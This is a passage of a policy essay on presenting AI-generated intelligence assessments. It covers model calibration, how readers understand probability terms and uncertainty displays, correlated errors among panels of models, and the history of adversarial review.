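where *y* is 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability she actually believes.

Suppose a system assigns 90 percent to each of 100 judgements and is right on 70. Each correct judgement adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. Its score is the average, (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. A system that assigned 50 percent to every judgement would also score 0.25. The first system would have scored 0.21 if it had assigned 70 percent to each.

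This overconfidence can change decisions. If a warning is 90 percent likely to be right, acting on it is justified as long as a false alarm would do less than nine times as much harm as a missed attack. At 70 percent, that limit falls to about two and a third times. If a false alarm would do five times as much harm, an official who relies on the system's figure will act when she should have held back.

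An agency can correct an AI system's overconfidence if the overconfidence is stable. If the agency knows that answers the system gives with 90 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, it can relabel them as 70 percent. This requires a record of how often the system's past answers to similar questions were right, and the agency has to build a new record when it changes the model.

Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. A system that assigns 70 percent to every judgement and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the reader decide which judgements to doubt. A second system might assign 95 percent to half of its judgements and 45 percent to the rest, and be right at those rates. It is also right 70 percent of the time overall, but its reader can tell which half is more likely to contain errors. Its Brier score is about 0.15, compared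 with 0.21 for the first system, where lower is better.

### How well calibrated current models are

Forecasting contests come closest to the predictive side of intelligence work, and AI systems have become much better at them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which frontier models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than someone who used only the base rate. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

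Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison sets improving AI systems against human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the point is fair. A contest with live opponents answers much of this objection. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

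These contests score the probabilities themselves, so a badly overconfident system couldn't do this well. But the leading entrants are mostly specialised forecasting systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. He adds that researchers still need to learn how far the success carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones, which officials often ask, such as how new sanctions would change the chance of a coup.

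Calibration differs sharply between models when they must find and combine evidence in a folder of documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about invented financial files, three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90 to 100 percent confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98 percent, but about 82 percent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged about 94 percent confidence on answers in the same range, and was right on 95 percent of them with only the relevant documents and 89 percent with the whole folder.

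When given the whole folder, the six models stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72 percent of their wrong answers. The automatic marker had rejected some correct answers, and provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half. No model declined to answer. The test is small and both companies have since released newer models, but an agency that interpreted "95 percent" the same way for these two systems would have misjudged at least one of them.

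Smaller, cheaper models may be worse at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 percent confidence would expect to score 0.1875, and five models did worse. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Within each generation the larger model was better calibrated, and the worst score belonged to a small model that Google had recently released. Agencies that process thousands of reports a day will be tempted to use small models for most of them.

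A system's estimates can also be badly calibrated for problems at the limit of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving 87 open problems in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62 percent, but it solved nine of the problems. The estimates scored 0.351, worse than assigning 50 percent to every problem. Still, about 71 percent of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. An analyst with a similar system could reasonably use its estimates to choose which leads to pursue first, but should not print them in a briefing.

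The first premise is therefore true of some systems on some kinds of question. An agency can find out whether it holds for a given system only by scoring that system on questions like the agency's own, many of which take years to resolve.

### Whether readers understand the words

In 1951 US agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers responsible for the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

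A fixed scale does little to prevent this if readers don't see it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). Without guidance, only 32 percent of readers' interpretations matched the official ranges. Letting people open the full table in a new window, or see the range by hovering over the term, didn't help much. Putting the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66 percent, though a third of the interpretations still didn't match.

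Language matters too, which is a complication for allies who share AI products in translation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer exam questions in five languages and express their certainty in words. When GPT-4o, the best of the three, used strong wording such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

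Readers relied on strongly worded answers 66 percent of the time in English and 79 percent in Japanese. The models hedged more in Japanese, in line with ordinary Japanese usage, but readers discounted the hedges. Cautious phrases can carry less weight where everyone uses them. The finding about readers doesn't depend on the models, which are now old, or on the combined risk figures that Rathi and colleagues calculate, which multiply error rates from exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia.

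### The objection that a precise figure adds authority

Numbers clear up some of the confusion that words cause, but they may suggest too much precision. The UK government has its analysts use words instead of figures such as 55 percent so that readers don't think a judgement is more precise than it is, since most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. The risk is greater with AI because people accept figures that seem to come from rules rather than from anyone's preferences, as Porter's history of cost-benefit analysis showed. A reader who sees "73 percent" in a machine's output may take it for a measurement, when the model has only generated a plausible number.

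Studies of human estimates suggest that the fear of numbers giving estimates undue authority is exaggerated. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser surveyed national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received words. Friedman and other colleagues then examined more than 800,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories made them less accurate, and the best forecasters' accuracy fell the most. Numbers also make estimates easier to check, because a phrase such as "a realistic possibility" has to be converted to a number before anyone can calculate its Brier score, a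 measure of forecast accuracy.

One result from the 2017 surveys supports the objectors. When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. These studies also dealt with human estimates, so they don't show how officials respond to a figure from a machine.

A sensible compromise is to print a range with the verbal term and put the system's record beside it. For example, an assessment might read "very likely (80–95 percent)", followed by a note that the system had been right in 71 percent of 140 earlier cases where it gave that range. Readers could see from the note that the stated range is too high, and they could ask to see the 140 cases. The note may also influence them more than the range does. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin found in 2022 that a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance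 of its advice more than its stated confidence did.

### Whether readers act on it

Readers who understand a warning may still respond by trusting everything less. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, was an early test of this with a language model. It asked 404 participants to answer medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. The study's abstract reports the gain in accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues describe the study as finding none.

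Later experiments have been less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues assigned 192 people to four groups of 48 and had each person answer eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step in the reasoning. The fourth saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

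Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent, about equally for right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that unshaded words look as though somebody has checked them. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check outside sources less often. They clicked on a source link in 32 percent of cases and ran a web search in 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent for people given no uncertainty information. One participant who saw the diagram explained that the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

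The study can't separate the effect of a display's detail from the effect of how confidence was estimated, because the shading used token probabilities and the other two displays used self-report. The answers also came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Even so, the result should worry an agency that plans to give officials a map of an AI's argument, because officials may rely on the map instead of using it to check the argument.

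Poelitz and colleagues tested what a warning needs to work. They showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task, in which the AI had chosen the wrong piece about 64 percent of the time, and asked whether they would accept each move. One group saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague, and a second saw precise descriptions of the chosen pieces. For a third group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to add expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves. For a fourth, they added the same expressions wherever the model's stated uncertainty was high.

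| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| | One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| | A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| | Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
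| | Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| | Description, doubts placed on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| | Description, doubts from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

Well-placed doubts helped people reject wrong moves and led them to reject few correct ones. Doubts based on the model's own uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, and people became much more likely to reject those 13. This group was worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the precise description with no doubts, although that difference could be due to chance. An agency can't place doubts the way the researchers did, because it would have to know the answers already, but it can insist on precision. A reader can compare "A's 4th Brigade will cross the river at the northern bridge by 10 March" with what she knows, whereas "A may increase pressure on the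 border" is too vague to compare.

A system can also express uncertainty by giving no answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser, and analysed results from 455 participants. The adviser commented on every decision for one group. The other group learned that it would comment only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of their first six decisions. The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

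Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38 to 53 percent. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73 to 68 percent, which could be chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded, so the effect depended on how expert they believed they were. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes stayed silent. Wolczynski and colleagues offer this as the explanation, but they estimate that it accounts for only about two percentage points of the increase.

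Ministers and senior officials tend to think of themselves as experts, so abstention could make them more receptive to AI analysis. Whether that is good depends on the analysis. The adviser in this experiment was always right, so the researchers measured only the acceptance of right answers. They also chose at random when the adviser abstained, so better advice did not cause the increase in acceptance. Random abstention by an AI system in a ministry might produce the same increase without making its analysis more reliable.

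### Whether it survives the summary

Decision-makers often read a summary of one or more assessments. Each person or program that shortens the text can leave out statements of uncertainty. If each of three successive summaries has an 80 percent chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat reaches the decision-maker about half the time.

The 2002 Iraq estimate is the best-known example. The classified version read "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The public version dropped "We judge that", which presented the judgement as fact.

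Language models can do this as well. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). The AI summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Newer models may do better, and the finding may not apply to intelligence reports. But where one AI system drafts an assessment and another condenses it for the minister, the agency should check whether the shorter version keeps the ranges and confidence statements. This check is easy because it requires only the two texts and no knowledge of what eventually happened.

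A summary can overstate likelihood by combining judgements, even if it keeps the caveats. Suppose an assessment gives a 70 percent chance that sanctions will weaken Country A's economy, 70 percent that its main ally will abandon it, and 70 percent that its president will agree to talks. Each is "likely" on the US scale. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, which is "unlikely" on the same scale. A summary that describes Country A as "likely to be weakened, isolated and ready to talk" would then imply about twice the actual probability, despite using the approved term.

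## Showing where models disagree

An agency can put the same question to several AI systems and show the decision-maker where their answers differ. If three systems predict that Country A will attack and a fourth doesn't, she can ask why the fourth gave a different answer, which she might not have thought to ask if she had seen only one confident answer. If all four predict an attack, she will probably trust the conclusion more, but whether she should depends on how likely the four were to make the same mistake.

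### Models, runs and parts of a system

A briefing that says "five AI analyses agree" can mean several things. The agency may have asked five separately trained models from different companies. These models are the most likely to make different mistakes, because different engineers chose their training data and methods. Much of that data still comes from the same public internet, however.

The agency may instead have run one model five times. If the runs disagree, the answer is unstable. But all five runs come from the same training, so a mistake the model learned will tend to appear in all of them.

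An agency may also compare parts of one system, such as a part that assesses satellite images and another that assesses intercepted messages. Their agreement gives some support to their conclusion if the images and messages are independent evidence, but less if the same model does both jobs, because the same assumptions affect both assessments.

Agreement between runs of the same model can be weak evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed work by 53 people on a graduate computing course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard science and mathematics questions 50 times each. On the science questions, the full-size model gave the same answer in at least 40 of the 50 runs about 77 percent of the time, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the results were similar in a small check of a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7,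 which was highly consistent on 88 percent of 48 questions and wrong on 36 percent of those.

Some of this consistency came from the order of the multiple-choice options rather than the subject of the question. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56 percent of the questions. An agency that reruns a question should therefore also reword it and rearrange the documents, since identical reruns can't reveal this kind of error.

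### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of questions, and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. They therefore agree on 68 percent of questions and are right on 64/68, or 94 percent, of those.

Now suppose that both models are wrong on 12 percent of questions. Each is still wrong on 20 percent, so each is wrong alone on 8 percent, and both are right on the remaining 72 percent. They agree on 84 percent of questions and are right on 72/84, or 86 percent, of those. About 14 in every 100 agreed answers are therefore wrong, while a reader who assumed independent errors would expect about 6.

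| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 12% of questions | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Models disagree | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Right when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Share of each model's errors that disagreement exposes | 80% | 40% | 0% |

Different models tend to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. This is called correlated error. A second model's agreement is evidence only to the extent that it would have disagreed if the first had been wrong. If the two models make identical errors, the second would never disagree, so its agreement adds nothing to the 80 percent the reader already had.

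Correlated errors make disagreement less frequent but no weaker as a warning. When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right, so each answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct however correlated the errors are. In the example, though, disagreement exposes 40 percent of each model's errors instead of 80 percent.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If two models pick the same general from 20 candidates for defence minister, they are unlikely to have chosen the same wrong name by chance, but both may have taken it from the same newspaper article. A panel of models also offers no protection against a forged report that every model reads.

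### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly through their answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

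Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even those built by different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that bought both models to get a second opinion would have gained almost no independent check.

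*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates "joint failure", the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is, from "error agreement", the probability that they give the same wrong answer given that both are wrong. The 60 percent is error agreement, whereas the 12 percent in the example is the share of all questions that both models get wrong. In the example, joint failure is 12/28, or 43 percent, and error agreement is 100 percent because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If the same two models answered four-option questions, were both wrong on 12 percent, and chose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases, they would be right about 91 percent of the time when they agreed.

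A better comparison for the example is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to connect it to the rate of shared error:

both wrong = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation. With both error rates at 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, which is the example's 12 percent.

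Measured correlations are a little lower than that. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found averages of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 models on two sets of questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven families. At a correlation of 0.4, the two models in the example would be right 87 percent of the time when they agreed, so 86 percent is a reasonable guide and 94 percent is too high.

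Larger panels suffer more from this than pairs do. A panel of *k* models with average correlation *ρ* carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For Kohli's nine models that comes to 2.2, and at the same correlation no number of extra models could raise it above 2.6. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, although independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of such questions. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

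Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to check product labels for online shops, 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt. The SynthAVE panel outperformed all of its members, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member.

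Even these correlations can understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on the same 17, or about 5 percent. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 percent. A majority vote can't give the right answer when every model is wrong, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate of how often that happens.

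The most encouraging result comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). Four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science problems, and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Inspection showed that four of the six were real errors, each caused by a convention or shortcut that the models shared. In one, they all reported a quantity per mole because that is the usual practice. Unanimity among good models from different companies is therefore strong evidence on questions like these, which have a definite answer that someone can work out. On political judgements, models probably share more conventions that could lead them to the same wrong answer. If most commentators write that Country A's president always backs down, every model that has learned from their work starts with that view.

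Agreement between models is much better evidence on some subjects than on others. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 freely available models judge claims as true or false. When both models in a typical pair accepted a claim, it was false less than 3 percent of the time for simple facts, but 8 to 37 percent of the time across three harder sets of claims. The models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so current systems should do better. In Ding's smaller comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the same 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance.

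### How people respond to agreement

Readers would have to discount agreement for correlated error without being told how much there is. The experiments suggest that they don't.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people for three prediction tasks. From a short profile, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. They answered, saw advice, and could then change their answer. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs. These advisers were simple statistical models, each right on 70 percent of cases, and a language model put their reasons into words.

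Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64 to 68 percent. Five advisers gave no significant gain over one on any task. For the other 88 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

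The table covers cases where a participant first disagreed with the majority of a three-member panel. Unanimity made participants much more likely to abandon their own answer, whether or not the panel was right.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| | Split | 46% | 40% | 6 |
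| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% | −4 |
| | Split | 31% | 25% | 6 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% | −9 |
| | Split | 37% | 35% | 2 |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than split ones. But participants facing a unanimous panel were hardly any better at telling when to switch, and on two tasks they switched slightly more often to wrong answers than to right ones. These figures average individual rates, many based on only a few cases, so the small differences in the last column mean little, but the increase in switching to wrong answers is large on all three tasks.

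People also respond to agreement that carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a system built on GPT-5.1. One call to the model assessed the photographs, another assessed the car's specifications, and a third used all the information to give the overall advice. Half the participants saw only the overall advice, and half also saw the two partial assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

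Discrimination, in the last column, is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong ones.

| Partial assessments | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Conflicted, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 15.0 |
| Conflicted, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 16.1 |

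When participants could see that the parts agreed, they accepted more of the right answers but corrected fewer of the wrong ones (25.0 percent instead of 37.5 percent). Their accuracy on these cars rose from 62.5 to about 66 percent, but only because the advice was usually right and they followed it more often. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell by about three points, which could be chance.

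The experiment shows that people will treat agreement as confirmation without any evidence that it is, and an agency could produce the same effect by running one model several times. But the experiment concerns parts of one system, and the researchers removed the link between agreement and accuracy on purpose, so it doesn't show that agreement between separately trained models is worthless. Warning readers may not be enough to stop them from treating agreement as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, in which people counted sources that relied on one another as separate confirmation, although the researchers had told them to give weight only to independent ones.

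### How people respond to disagreement

In Tsuchiya and Baba's five-member panels, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. People who first disagreed with the majority about reoffending switched 67 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 38 percent of the time when one member dissented. On the dating task, the rate fell from 65 to 42 percent. It also fell on the income task, from 88 to 74 percent, but that drop could be due to chance. Participants' accuracy still improved on all three tasks after they saw four-to-one advice.

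Three-to-two splits were less useful. Participants switched to the majority in fewer than a third of cases, and the advice didn't make their answers significantly more accurate on any task. Their confidence fell clearly on two of the three tasks. One participant, who had a panel of three, wrote that "sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me". A drop in confidence is a reasonable response to a near-even split, so calling it confusion may sometimes be too harsh. But a panel that leaves an official as unsure as before gives her little help when she has to decide by the evening.

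According to Mishra and colleagues, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) that a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the used-car experiment, however, showing participants the disagreement changed almost nothing. They may not have learned what it meant for the reliability of the advice, or a disagreement inside one system may seem less serious than an objection from a separate adviser.

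The best evidence that disagreement can reduce over-reliance comes from Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*. They asked 178 people to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were real and which had been invented, and assigned each person to one of four kinds of AI help:

- a model's prediction alone;
- the prediction with an explanation, which highlighted the words that supported it;
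- the prediction and its explanation, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and explanation;
- the prediction with the first model's evidence both for and against it.

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong predictions than people who saw a single explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's evidence for and against its prediction. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

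That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers had picked reviews on which the first model was right only 12 times out of 20. When a model is 60 percent accurate, people who accept fewer of its wrong predictions keep the same overall accuracy only if their acceptance of right predictions also falls, by two percentage points for every three-point fall in their acceptance of wrong ones. Most of the effect may therefore have been a general loss of trust in the model. A separate group of 45 people who had no AI help scored 61 percent, and the people who saw dissent agreed with the model about as often as that group did. Ignoring the model didn't lower their accuracy here, but it would lower it a great deal if the model were right 90 percent of the time.

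Mishra and colleagues say this study found that adding each model's explanation to a simple signal of disagreement could increase over-reliance. The paper reports no such result, and the study could not have produced one because none of its four groups saw disagreement without explanations. The group that saw dissenting explanations relied less on wrong predictions.

### What to show the reader

Mishra and colleagues suggest mentioning the comparison only when the models conflict, to avoid the extra acceptance that visible agreement produced. This suits runs of one model and parts of one system, where agreement is weak evidence. But readers who know the rule will assume the models agreed whenever no comparison appears. And if the models really are different, readers who aren't told about agreement miss useful evidence, because in the example agreement raises the chance that the answer is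 right from 80 to 86 percent.

A second approach is to tell the reader what a conflict implies. For the two models in the example, the note could read: "On 200 earlier questions of this kind, the models' answer was right 86 percent of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, each was right half the time." The reader can then judge how much weight to give agreement and treat disagreement as a warning to act on. Nobody has yet tested such a note, and Mishra and colleagues list it among the questions for future research. Writing one requires past questions with known answers.

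Where there is no such record, the agency can at least explain why the models disagree. In the used-car experiment, each explanation supported its own assessment and none addressed why the two differed. The agency could instead write: "Three models predict an attack before June. The fourth does not, because it treats the fuel movements as preparation for the annual exercise." The official can then ask her analysts whether an exercise is due.

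Tsuchiya and Baba recommend keeping minority views and using them to prompt reflection, since one dissenter was enough to make people reconsider. They also warn against overloading readers, and suggest arranging the models' reasons so they are easy to compare. Reporting only the outcome of a debate between the models would be shorter, but it could filter out disagreement that the reader needed to see. A model's dissent is some evidence that the majority is wrong if the model reached a different conclusion, but not if it was assigned to object, although an assigned objection may still contain a good argument.

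A sensible report would give the number of models behind each answer, the point on which the minority differs, and the panel's past record if there is one. If the panel is split almost evenly, the report should state plainly that the panel doesn't settle the question. This advice rests on experiments in which members of the public judged cars, reviews and strangers' incomes, so an agency should test the format on its own officials before requiring it.

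### Who chooses the panel

An agency that can choose which models to include in a panel can manufacture agreement. Suppose it has access to six models, each wrong on 20 percent of yes/no questions, with independent errors. If it has to use two particular models, both will give the wrong answer on 4 percent of questions. If it can see all six answers before choosing which two to report, then on 34 percent of questions it can find two models that give the wrong answer. It can do the same with repeated runs or reworded prompts.

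The agency should fix a panel of models for a whole class of questions, such as border crises, before anyone asks one. Someone outside the team that drafts the assessments should choose the panel, and the agency should report every model's answer, including any it later sets aside. An office could still try questions privately and submit only those whose answers it likes, which is one reason to keep a record of all runs. Together, these measures remove the easiest way to manipulate the results and make the remaining ways easier to detect.

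The agency also needs a rule for choosing models for the panel, and "one model from each company" is a poor one. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

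How often two models are wrong together depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. Two models that are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, with a correlation of 0.5, are both wrong on 5.5 percent. Two that are each wrong on 20 percent, with a correlation of only 0.1, are both wrong on 5.6 percent. An agency that adds a weak model for diversity can therefore end up with no fewer shared errors than before.

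A better rule is to choose good models that the agency has seen fail on different questions. Chen shows that an agency can use one set of questions with known answers to estimate how often all the models on a panel are wrong together, and that this rate limits what any vote among them can achieve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* reports that an estimate of how differently models generate their answers also predicts how often they fail together. That estimate could help the agency choose which models to test.

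Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two models each accept both "Country A will attack before June" and "Country A will not attack before June", analysts can tell before June that both have made an error. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent and look the same as two models that are right.

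## Requiring an adversarial review

An adversarial review deliberately gives the decision-maker the strongest argument that the analysis is wrong, whereas a panel of AI models produces an objection only if one of them happens to disagree.

People often call adversarial review "red teaming", after the military practice of having one side play the enemy in an exercise. The term now covers four quite different activities.

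### Four meanings of red teaming

- System testing: testers try to make an AI system fail before anyone uses it, for example by getting it to invent a source. They examine the system, not any analysis it will later write.
- Devil's advocacy: someone argues against a particular conclusion because that is the assigned role, whatever he or she believes.
- A rival team: a second group receives the same evidence as the first and writes its own assessment, which may or may not differ.
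- Sincere dissent: someone objects because he or she thinks the conclusion is wrong.

In AI policy, a red-teaming requirement usually means testing the system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the term for structured efforts to find flaws in an AI system. A model can pass all such tests and still misjudge a country's intentions later. US intelligence law uses "red-team analysis" to mean challenging the conclusions in a finished product, which can be done by a devil's advocate or a rival team. Pfaff's proposal to protect devil's advocacy when analysts use AI is also this kind of review. A mandate to review AI analyses has to require either a devil's advocate or a rival team, because nobody can order an official to disagree sincerely.

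### What agencies have already tried

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that US estimates understated the growth of Soviet strategic weapons. The CIA's director, William Colby, put off the board's request for a competing analysis, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to one in 1976. Three groups of outside experts, together called Team B, examined the data available to the agencies' analysts. Two groups worked on technical questions and the third on Soviet objectives.

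The results differed sharply between the technical questions and Soviet objectives, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The technical discussions involved give-and-take, and the outsiders contributed constructively. On Soviet objectives, the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome, because they all came from one segment of opinion. That panel also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents, and someone leaked a garbled account to the press.

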